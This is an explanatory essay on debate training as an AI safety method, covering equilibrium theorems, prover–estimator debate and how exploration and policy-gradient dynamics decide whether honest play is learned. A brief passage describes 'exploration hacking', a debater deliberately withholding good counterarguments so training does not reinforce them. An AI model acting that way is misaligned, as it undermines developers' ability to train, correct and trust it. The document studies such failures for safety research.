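# Exploration and coverage assumptions in convergence arguments for debate training

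## How debate training works and where exploration enters

Debate training is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and a learning algorithm makes the winner's way of arguing more likely next time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the premise holds, a debater that gets good enough at winning should end up honest.

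Theorists have since worked mostly on what the best play in such games looks like. How debaters learn to play that way is a separate problem. A learning algorithm can only reward arguments that the debaters produce.

### One question, from opening answers to verdict

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The game is zero-sum and continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Switching answers midway counts as a loss. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply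 to Alaska.

These rules, together with the payoffs the judge assigns, make up a debate protocol. The debaters follow one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. The debate gives evidence about the best answer, much as a single game of Go between strong players gives evidence about the best opening move. The quality of that evidence depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob hadn't thought of the expedited passport, the judge would have sent the traveller to Alaska, and nothing in the transcript would have shown that an argument was missing.

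Each debater is a language model with a policy, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over the next action. For a debater, the history is the question plus the messages so far, and the action is the next message. The model's weights determine those probabilities, and training changes the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes a training loop in which the model produces several complete attempts at a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

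In debate, the score usually comes from the verdict alone. This is a terminal reward, meaning that it arrives only once, at the end. The passport objection and the reply that defeated it are not scored separately. Leike and colleagues use the term "credit assignment problem" for working out which earlier move deserved the credit, and they note that sparse rewards can make this very hard.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Google model on mathematics problems (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The model writes a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker model with fixed weights judges the debate. The experimenters sample the judge eight times per debate and average the votes, so if six of eight favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The reward does not use an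 answer key. The training is a form of self-play, because one set of weights plays both roles and learns from both.

### Equilibria and the three claims

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The two-move version of the vacation game shows why one might expect honesty at such an equilibrium. If Alice opens with anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so her only safe opening is the true answer. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy first, the follower responds as well as possible, and the leader's strategy is the one that does best given that response. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a Stackelberg equilibrium because their method for constructing one debater works only after the other debater's strategy is fixed.

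*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that debate training reaches equilibrium when neither debater could raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy across all debates. A debater can still win a particular debate with a poor policy or lose one with an equilibrium policy.

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained this way. Three of their claims concern the system itself:

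- at the equilibrium of the debate game, the system's answers are nearly always correct;
- training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium;
- the trained behaviour persists once people use the system.

They add a fourth claim, that the setting can tolerate occasional errors. Each claim can fail independently of the others. A protocol whose equilibria are all honest still yields a dishonest model if training stops somewhere else, and perfect convergence is harmful when the judge rewards persuasive falsehoods. Theorems about debate protocols concern correctness at equilibrium. Exploration, which means sampling strategies other than the currently preferred one so that training can observe their reward, affects whether training reaches equilibrium.

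### What the 2018 proposal assumed about training

From the start, Irving and colleagues separated the question of whether near-optimal play is honest from the question of whether practical algorithms can find such play. They hoped that some version of gradient descent (adjusting the weights in small steps towards higher reward), probably using self-play, would find approximate Nash equilibria and that training would be stable around them. They based this hope on the success of self-play in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, but said they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play.

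They did give a reason for optimism related to exploration, which is that self-play provides a natural curriculum. A beginner Alice faces a beginner Bob, so she needs only a slightly better argument to win, and as she improves, he has to improve as well. This makes early rewards easier to find, but it doesn't determine which strategies earn them. If a bluff beats the current Bob, training reinforces the bluff until some Bob happens to produce the rebuttal.

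Irving and colleagues worried mainly that debaters might forget how to refute lies. Both debaters first learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once both are honest, they have few lies to refute and lose the skill, so one of them can lie again and win for a while. Seen as a sampling problem, this means that exploration matters both before and after training finds honest play, because a rebuttal that no opponent provokes earns no reward and so isn't maintained. Irving and colleagues suggested training against a pool of opponents saved from different stages, but they said this was neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary. The first AlphaGo system used such a pool, and its successors did not.

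The experiment in the 2018 paper could not test whether a learner would find the honest strategy through exploration. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else, and with six pixels the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels to 88.9%. The debaters had no learned policies and chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, running 10,000 simulated continuations with full access to the judge. The experimenters also assigned one side to be honest.

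Kenton and colleagues have since looked for the cycle in a real training run. They played saved versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Alice seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, after which win rates were fairly steady, with no clear cycling. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one kind of task. The comparisons reached only 5% of training in either direction, so they could have missed a slow cycle. A plateau is also weak evidence of equilibrium, since debaters will stop improving whenever neither samples anything better than what it already does.

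### The wait for an honest argument

The honest strategy is to give the correct answer, support true claims and attack false ones. Let p0 be the probability that the base model, from which debate training starts, plays this strategy in a given debate. Suppose for now that debates are independent and p0 stays constant. The probability that the honest strategy never appears in n debates is (1 − p0)^n, so the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p0)^n. On average, it first appears after 1/p0 debates.

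| | p0 = 1 in 100 | p0 = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for first appearance | 100 debates | 1,000,000 debates |
| Chance of appearing within 100 debates | 63% | 0.01% |
| Chance of appearing within 10,000 debates | almost 100% | 1% |
| Chance of appearing within 1,000,000 debates | almost 100% | 63% |
| Debates needed for a 95% chance | 299 | about 3 million |

After the average wait of 1/p tries, the chance of having seen nothing is still more than one in three. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which studies learning in games where players move simultaneously, uses the general result that about (1/p) · ln(1/δ) independent tries are enough to reduce the chance of seeing nothing to δ. For δ of 5%, the logarithm is about 3, so the number of tries needed is about three times the average wait.

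The probability of playing an honest strategy can be as low as one in a million because a strategy is a sequence of messages, and their probabilities multiply. If a debater picks the honest message one time in ten at each turn, it plays honestly throughout a two-turn debate once in 100 tries and throughout a six-turn debate once in a million.

p0 changes during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to a rare correct action in small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but after it has failed twice, switching to another tool is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often this switch appeared in the training data. When it made up at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. The runs instead reduced the switch's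 already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still worked often enough to be reinforced.

A single chance appearance of the winning switch was not enough for a run to learn it either. The algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and it learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch predicted whether a run would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had looked undiscoverable.

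These models had at most 85 million parameters, played alone and were trained with one family of algorithms, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say the figure of 35 is specific to their setting. It can still illustrate how many more debates a model may need to learn the honest strategy than to sample it once. Suppose debates come in groups of 16 and the honest strategy wins whenever it appears. If p0 is 1 in 100, 35 successful groups take roughly 3,800 debates, while 299 debates make it nearly certain that the strategy appears at least once. If p0 is 1 in 1,000,000, 35 successful groups take about 35 million debates.

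That assumption is optimistic for debate, where an honest argument has to persuade the current judge against the current opponent. If it wins only a fraction w of the time, the average wait for its first win is 1/(p0 · w). Kenton and colleagues ran a side experiment in which a low w may have slowed learning. When they used the answer key to reward Bob for classifying solutions as right or wrong, Bob learned to classify them accurately. When they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, Bob improved only slowly, which they suspect was because the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy.

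General convergence results for reinforcement learning assume away the problem of waiting times. The survey *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) reports that these results typically require the learner to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. In debate, a state is a whole transcript and an action is any possible next message, so no training run comes close to meeting this requirement. A usable argument needs a weaker condition, usually called coverage, which requires only enough probability on the strategies that matter.

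### Why the honest strategy may not appear

Sometimes the model cannot produce the winning move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a debate over whether a very large number is prime. Alice falsely claims that it is, splits the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that a factor exists, but to win he must name the range that contains it, and for suitably chosen numbers nobody knows an efficient way to find that range. Apart from lucky guesses, p0 is zero here. Running more debates won't help, though a different protocol might.

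In other cases the model can produce the honest strategy but rarely does. The arithmetic describes this case, and a larger budget can fix it if training doesn't eliminate the strategy first. That can happen even while performance appears to improve. In the runs behind *What Broke & Why*, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while best-of-64 coverage, roughly the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts, fell by about three.

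The remaining possibility is that the model avoids the strategy on purpose so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and their example is a debater that withholds certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The waiting-time formula is then unreliable, because a p0 measured outside training may have little relation to how often the model samples the strategy during training.

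If 10,000 debates contain no honest play, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability under those conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. But we cannot tell from this count alone whether the model lacks the ability, would have shown it somewhere in the next million debates, or is holding it back.

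## What the equilibrium theorems prove and what they leave to training

In the prime-number debate, Bob knows that Alice's argument contains a false step, but he loses because he can't say which step it is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). They encountered the problem while testing debate with human debaters and had no fix for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate in response and proved that honest play exists and is rewarded. Their theorems don't establish whether a learner would ever sample that play.

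### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's version of the example uses RSA-2048, a very large number built to resist factoring. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors because a proven test classifies it as composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. As with Alice's ranges, reliably finding the false claim would mean factoring the number, so the honest debater can only reply that something in the argument must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. A judge who follows both arguments down to small steps will find that every step of the honest one is correct, and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one.

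Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a flaw in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so an opponent's failure to find a flaw would be evidence that there isn't one. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, because they could build an obfuscated argument for every one. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has enough plausible false premises to support a false answer. The honest arguments looked no simpler, and two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out.

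They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail. Debate might still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but those arguments may have to be small relative to the computation spent on training.

### Prover–estimator debate, round by round

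In prover–estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong in a particular direction. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of two and six levels of decomposition, a debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and Alice receives 1/128 of a point if the draw matches her answer.
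2. Alice calls Bob's estimate too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then hold (1) or fail (0). If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", the sign flips, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing. In this round, the protocol multiplies the amount by 1/64.
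5. Alice picks one subclaim to debate next. Bob's probability for it becomes the estimate under dispute, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with weights of 1/32, 1/16 and so on.
6. At the bottom, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice states the relevant piece of evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, and a person judges it. The payoff is that verdict minus Bob's estimate, with the sign Alice chose, at full weight.

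Bob receives the negative of whatever Alice receives.

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a piece of code works, and Bob gives this a 50% chance. Alice says that is too low and offers four true subclaims, any three of which would establish the claim. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent 90% chance, he implies a 95% chance for the original claim, and the mismatch of 0.45 earns Alice about 0.007 points. He could avoid this loss by choosing subclaim probabilities that imply 50%, but then he must underrate at least one subclaim by at least 0.25, and Alice can pick that one. Bob can halve his error this way at every level, but the weight doubles each time. By the bottom, his original error of 0.5 has shrunk to about 0.008, but it is scored against the human verdict at full weight. He would have lost the same amount by telling the truth in the first round of decomposition.

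Now suppose Alice's conclusion is false. It rests on q subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 1/q, and by 1/q² if she does this again. She gains almost nothing, even though Bob never finds the false subclaim.

### Stability and its correction

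The first of these examples works because the claim still holds if one subclaim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. An earlier preprint applied this definition to conditional probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given the answers to those before it), which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities (the overall probability of each subclaim) and credits three of its authors with finding and fixing the error.

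The difference matters when subclaims fail together. For example, a conclusion might rest on four true subclaims and fail only if at least two of them are false. If Bob gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false, independently, the conclusion fails with probability 0.06%. If he thinks they fail in pairs, that probability can reach 2%. Markov's inequality shows that this is the worst case. The expected number of false subclaims is at most 4ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 4ε/2, which gives ρ = 2. By the same reasoning, a conclusion that fails only when at least m of its q subclaims fail has ρ = q/m.

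An argument in which every step must hold has m = 1 and therefore ρ = q. Beth Barnes objected to this gap in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She wrote that the stability condition, as then defined, excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs, and that the protocol does not solve the examples that first raised the problem. The corrected definition formally allows such arguments, but at ρ = q they lose the protocol's advantage in training.

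Brown-Cohen and Irving showed, under the older definition, that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth. They acknowledge that how often real questions come with such evidence is an open empirical question.

### The two theorems

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions drawn from a fixed distribution, where either answer has a proof that someone could check, given enough time and human judgments. A decomposition splits each question into q subclaims at each of d levels. The prover chooses from a set of possible strategies, for example everything a network of a given size can compute. Theorem 6.1 has two halves, completeness and soundness. Completeness requires two conditions:

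- *There exists* a single strategy in the prover's set that correctly answers the question, every subclaim and every piece of bottom-level evidence, for at least a share 1 − γ of questions, where γ is below one half. The paper calls this provability.
- The decomposition that this strategy uses is ρ-stable for at least a share 1 − γ of questions.

Under these conditions, *there exists* an honest Alice in the set whose expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. This holds against every Bob, however much computing power he has.

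Soundness does not require provability or stability. For every Alice in the set and every margin η above zero, *there exists* a Bob who keeps her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. A circuit (a fixed network of simple operations) can compute this Bob's strategy if it can query Alice's strategy at each operation. For questions of n bits, the circuit's size is at most on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η².

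Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves. It covers approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads and neither player could gain more than α by changing strategy. If α and η are each at most about ε/ρ^(d+1), and questions that violate provability or stability are rare enough to lower the honest Alice's average payoff by at most 2ε/ρ^(d+1), then Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium. The proof bounds the share f of questions she gets wrong. A good Bob can limit her payoff to (1 − f)/ρ^(d+1) + η, while honest play would guarantee her (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). At equilibrium, Alice and Bob are each within α of the best they could do, so f must be below 5ε.

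These tolerances are tight. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 2 and d = 6, ε must be 1% and α must be below 1/12,800 of a point, even though a single final-round reward can reach a whole point. Alice can lose a point or more in one debate, so in the worst case the guarantee holds only if provability and stability fail on fewer than about one question in 10,000.

### Existence and the probability of sampling

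Each "there exists" above refers to a member of a set of strategies, and the theorems put no probability distribution on that set. Two base models with the same architecture could play the honest prover's strategy at very different rates, one in a tenth of debates and the other in a billionth. The prover's strategy set, the honest payoff, the equilibria and every constant in the theorems would be the same for both. Since p0 doesn't appear in the theorems, no conclusion about p0 follows from them.

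Bob's strategy raises a further difficulty, because the proof constructs it by a method that looks like training. Bob starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. The method then searches for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that distinguishes his estimates from the true answers. If such a test exists, a step of online gradient descent adjusts his estimates to defeat it, and the search starts again. This takes at most on the order of 2^q/δ² steps, where δ is the advantage a test must have to count.

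Nobody can carry this out, because each step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims, which the debate is supposed to help establish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in an appendix that the algorithm "cannot be run", because the truth is available only with exponential computing power. The construction bounds the size of the finished Bob but doesn't give a way to find him. In a real run, a learner has to find a comparable Bob using payoffs from consistency checks and final-round verdicts.

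Even the finished Bob may be large. Commenting on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Jacob Pfau suggested that proving small circuits exist may be too weak a result to matter in practice. With q = 4, d = 6, ρ = 2 and the tolerances for 95% accuracy, the size formula gives about 10^14 operations for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper bound, and a much smaller Bob might do as well. For a fixed width and depth, Bob's size grows only in proportion to the length of the question. It is still unknown whether a trainable model could contain such a Bob.

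The comparison with Alice's computing power assumes that the debaters have similar knowledge. Irving wrote in the same discussion that the protocol needs some version of "B knows what A knows". If Alice is a much stronger model, or can conceal her reasoning, she may be able to use arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### How many debates before a signal appears

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make one quantitative argument about training. In naive recursive debate, Alice can hide one false subclaim among q at each of d levels. If Bob chooses subclaims at random, he reaches the flaw with probability 1/q^d, so training needs about q^d debates before he finds a flaw. In prover–estimator debate, the reward gap Δ is on the order of 1/ρ^d, so they conclude that about ρ^d debates are enough for a useful training signal.

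With four subclaims, six levels and ρ = 2, this comes to 4^6 = 4,096 debates, compared with 2^6 = 64. The example illustrates the paper's formulas but does not come from the paper. If every step must hold, ρ is 4 and both counts are 4,096.

The saving comes from redundancy in the argument, which naive recursion could also exploit. Suppose its rules forced Alice to assert all four subclaims at every level, and that a conclusion could be false only if at least two of its subclaims were. If the top-level conclusion were false, choosing a subclaim at random at each level would then follow false ones all the way down with probability at least 1/64. Barnes and Christiano had robust arguments of this kind in mind when they allowed for random checking. Prover–estimator debate improves on this because nobody has to enforce the redundancy. If Alice offers a fragile argument, Bob can lower her payoff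 by spreading doubt over its subclaims.

The counts of 4,096 and 64 also assume that the signal is easy to distinguish from noise once it appears. The paper doesn't consider noise, so the calculation here is independent of it. If payoffs have standard deviation σ, the average over N debates has a standard error of σ/√N, so detecting a gap of Δ takes on the order of σ²/Δ² debates. When nearly all debates have the same payoff and a share Δ of them differ by one point, as with Bob's rare catches in naive recursion with a reliable judge, σ² is about Δ and the count is about 1/Δ. When payoffs vary substantially in every debate, σ² does not shrink with the gap, and the count grows as 1/Δ².

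Prover–estimator debate can produce either kind of payoff. Its final reward is the difference between a human verdict of 0 or 1 and Bob's estimate. If Bob's estimate p is calibrated, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). Detection in 64 debates requires his final-round estimate to be within about 1.6 percentage points of 0 or 1. If his estimate is 50%, σ is 0.5 and detection takes about 1,024 debates.

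| Protocol, with q = 4 and d = 6 | Gap Δ | Debates if payoffs rarely vary (1/Δ) | Debates if σ = 0.5 (0.25/Δ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion, one hidden flaw | 1/4,096 | 4,096 | 4.2 million |
| Prover–estimator, ρ = 2, gap 1/ρ^d | 1/64 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Prover–estimator, ρ = 2, exact bound 1/ρ^(d+1) | 1/128 | 128 | 4,096 |

Prover–estimator debate keeps its advantage over naive recursion if both protocols are equally noisy, but it can lose that advantage if only its own payoffs are noisy. For example, with six subclaims, two of which must fail, ρ is 3. Six levels then take about 133,000 noisy prover–estimator debates, compared with about 47,000 for naive recursion with a reliable judge.

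The gaps in training will usually be smaller than those in the table, which are between an honest Alice and one who is always wrong. If Alice is wrong on 10% of questions, the bound gives a gap of only 1/1,280 between her strategy and the honest one, and the noisy count rises to about 410,000.

All these counts include only debates in which the relevant strategy is played. If the base model plays the honest prover's strategy in one debate out of 100, collecting 64 honest debates takes about 6,400 debates, and collecting 1,024 takes about 102,400. The total number of debates needed therefore depends both on p0, which determines how often the learner samples a better strategy, and on the reward gap, which determines how quickly it can recognise one among its samples.

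### Whether standard training methods are enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that debaters can be trained with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. A method that reaches an equilibrium within the required tolerance would satisfy the premise of Theorem 6.2, but they don't show that any method reaches such an equilibrium for language models.

The closest results are about regret, the extra reward a player could have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. When both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how to achieve this when the actions are sentences, which are too numerous to list. It assumes an oracle, a procedure that searches every possible action and returns the best reply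 to the opponent's past play. Even a perfect oracle is not enough in general, because an efficient algorithm using it can still have regret on the order of √N, where N is the number of actions. For 100-bit messages, √N is about 10^15. If the oracle adds suitable random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret after T rounds falls to the order of √(T · ln N).

The improvement is very large, but it depends on an oracle that finds the best message among all N. Chen and colleagues count each call as a single unit of time, even if the best message is an honest argument that a language model would produce once in a million attempts. By this formula, ignoring constants, bringing average regret down to 1/12,800 with 100-bit messages takes about 11 billion rounds, although a particular game could converge sooner. The guarantee also applies to play averaged over all rounds, whereas a developer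 would normally deploy the final model.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply. This fits the leader–follower structure and seems sensible, but the extra updates help only if Bob samples better estimates than his current ones.

They also claim that Alice's expected payoff can be used to tell whether training has succeeded. A low payoff is informative because honest play guarantees Alice at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If her payoff is clearly lower, either she is not playing honestly or the theorem's conditions fail.

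Alice can get a high payoff by answering correctly or by exploiting a weak Bob. The theorem limits a dishonest Alice's payoff against the Bob it proves exists, but the trained Bob may be worse. With ρ = 2 and d = 6, the right answer to the original question is worth at most 1/128 of a point, or about 0.008. An Alice who answers every question wrongly but gains an average of 0.01 points by predicting Bob's later errors is above the threshold. A payoff well above 1/128 is therefore a sign that Bob is undertrained. Near 1/128, losses from wrong answers and gains from Bob's mistakes can cancel out.

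A developer could freeze Alice and train a fresh Bob against her. If her payoff drops, the original Bob was not a best response to her. If it stays the same, the developer knows only that the second run found no better Bob. Measuring her payoff to the tolerance for 95% accuracy is also hard, because with a per-debate standard deviation of σ = 0.5, it takes about 41 million debates to reduce the standard error to 1/12,800.

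### Doubly-efficient debate

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids both obfuscation and the shrinking reward gap. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of T · log T and the judge needs a constant number of human judgments. This version lets participants question independent copies of the debaters, and honest play wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

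When human judgments vary randomly, the theorem also requires that a change in the judgments' probabilities change the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The judge then needs on the order of K² judgments. An honest Alice wins at least three-fifths of debates when her claim is true, and an honest Bob holds her to at most two-fifths when it is false. This gap of one-fifth doesn't shrink as the argument gets longer, so a handful of debates is enough to detect it.

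Producing the argument is still difficult. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, it writes a flawless 1,000-step argument about once in 23,000 attempts. For problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, the theorems also assume that the honest debater already has a solution, called a witness. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning, and the witness is a research plan and a justification for it. The theorem guarantees an efficient way to defend a sound plan but doesn't cover how to find one.

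In describing training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that pretrained models learn to win through self-play and can predict human judgments very accurately. The open problems they list concern the debaters' power and the judge's reliability, not convergence. They also had a computer check a proof of the theorem about random judgments, which removes doubt about the mathematics but is not evidence about learning. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols with a single prover. Without an opponent, there is no two-player training process to stabilise, but the prover still has to find a convincing proof.

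### Learning how the judge decides

All of these equilibrium results take the judge's rule as given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead has the debaters learn it. At the start, they know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges. For each new question, one debater proposes an answer and both exchange arguments. They then see the judge's verdict but are not told whether the answer was correct. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers they propose over time.

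Lechner and colleagues show that, in this setting, adversarial debaters cannot learn some debate problems at all, while cooperative debaters learn them with a constant number of mistakes. This is plausible because debaters learn only from the verdicts, and the opponent chooses half of the arguments that lead to them. A cooperative opponent can choose objections that reveal how the judge decides, but a competitive one is rewarded only for winning.

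These are specially constructed problems, so they don't show that language models would fail in the same way. But they are counterexamples to the general claim that if honest play wins, debaters who compete will learn it.

Lechner and colleagues also find that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels need not add many more than k mistakes in the long run. In debate, a learner can solve some problems with at most ten mistakes when every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts on those problems force every learner to make on the order of 10 × k mistakes.

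## How policy-gradient learning behaves when only the final verdict is rewarded

The debate counts in the previous section assume a learner that averages the payoffs of two strategies and compares them. Language models usually learn by a policy-gradient method instead, which moves the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Each update shifts a little probability between the strategies, and the size of the shift depends on how much probability the better strategy already has. A rare honest strategy therefore gains probability very slowly, even if it wins every time it is used.

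### The update for two strategies

Suppose a debater has only two strategies, honest and dishonest, and faces an opponent and a judge that don't change. The honest strategy has expected payoff r_H, the dishonest one r_D, and the reward gap is Δ = r_H − r_D. The policy keeps one adjustable score for each strategy, θ_H and θ_D, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of honest play is

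p = exp(θ_H) / (exp(θ_H) + exp(θ_D)),

and the expected payoff is J = r_D + pΔ.

For a softmax policy, the gradient for each score is the probability of that action multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff, a formula set out by Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Applied to the two strategies, it gives:

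- for θ_H: p · (r_H − J) = p(1 − p)Δ
- for θ_D: (1 − p) · (r_D − J) = −p(1 − p)Δ

The difference between the scores grows at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. A small change in that difference changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ, or about 2p²Δ when p is small.

One factor of p arises because the honest strategy contributes to the expected payoff in proportion to how often the debater plays it. The other comes from the softmax, where raising a score by a fixed amount multiplies a small probability by a fixed factor and so adds little to it.

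While p is small, 1/p falls at a constant rate of 2Δ, so escaping from a starting value of p0 takes about 1/(2 · p0 · Δ) units of time, where one unit is one update with a step size of one. With p0 = 0.0001 and Δ = 0.5, this estimate is 10,000 units. The full equation gives 10,017 units for p to reach 50%.

Most of that time passes without visible progress. In the first 5,000 units, p rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. It reaches 1% after about 9,900 units and 50% about 110 units later. A developer who stopped the run at 9,000 units would have seen the average payoff rise by less than 0.0005, and would probably conclude that training had converged.

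### Natural gradients and sampled payoffs

In theory, the natural policy gradient removes this slow start. It measures a step by how much it changes the distribution over actions, whereas the plain gradient measures it by how much it changes the scores. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for softmax policies, each natural-gradient update multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of its advantage (its payoff minus the average) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With two strategies, the odds of honest play grow by a factor of e^Δ per unit of time, however small they are, so the probability of honest play reaches 50% after about ln(1/p0)/Δ units.

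| Starting probability and reward gap | Plain gradient, 1/(2 · p0 · Δ) | Natural gradient, ln(1/p0)/Δ |
|---|---|---|
| p0 = 1 in 100, Δ = 0.5 | 100 | 9 |
| p0 = 1 in 10,000, Δ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 18 |
| p0 = 1 in 1,000,000, Δ = 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 28 |
| p0 = 1 in 10,000, Δ = 1/128 | 640,000 | 1,200 |

The last row uses the gap that prover–estimator debate guarantees with ρ = 2 and six levels.

Both columns assume exact payoffs, so the learner has the payoff of honest play, r_H, without having to try it. In practice it has to estimate r_H from honest debates, and at p0 = 0.0001 the first one arrives after 10,000 debates on average. If the natural gradient needs just one honest debate per unit of time, the early units take about 10,000 debates each, and later units take fewer as p grows. The total is about 1/(p0 · Δ), or 20,000 debates, and half of them fall within the first 1.4 units.

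Assuming one honest debate per unit is optimistic. To keep the estimate correct on average, the learner has to weight each sampled payoff by 1/p, where p is the probability of the strategy that produced it, so the payoff from the first honest debate is multiplied by 10,000. If the judge gets that debate wrong, the update can reduce the honest strategy's probability to almost zero. Smaller steps or larger batches prevent this, but both require more debates.

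When payoffs are sampled, the plain gradient does about as well as the natural gradient. With one debate per update, a step size of one and a reliable judge, each honest debate multiplies the odds of honest play by e^(2Δ), or about 2.7. The first honest debate takes 10,000 debates on average, and the second takes about 3,700 more. The probability of honest play reaches about 50% after ten honest debates, which take roughly 16,000 debates in total. So the natural gradient's advantage came almost entirely from using information that a real learner doesn't have yet.

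### What the convergence theorems assume

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the plain softmax policy gradient eventually converges to the best policy. Their theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate score for every action in every state. It also requires training to start some episodes from every state, which in debate means every possible partial transcript.

Mei and colleagues call this last condition "sufficient exploration" and show how training can fail without it. In their counterexample, the learner never leaves the state where an episode starts. If training never starts in a particular state, the gradient for that state's scores is zero, so the policy there stays wrong.

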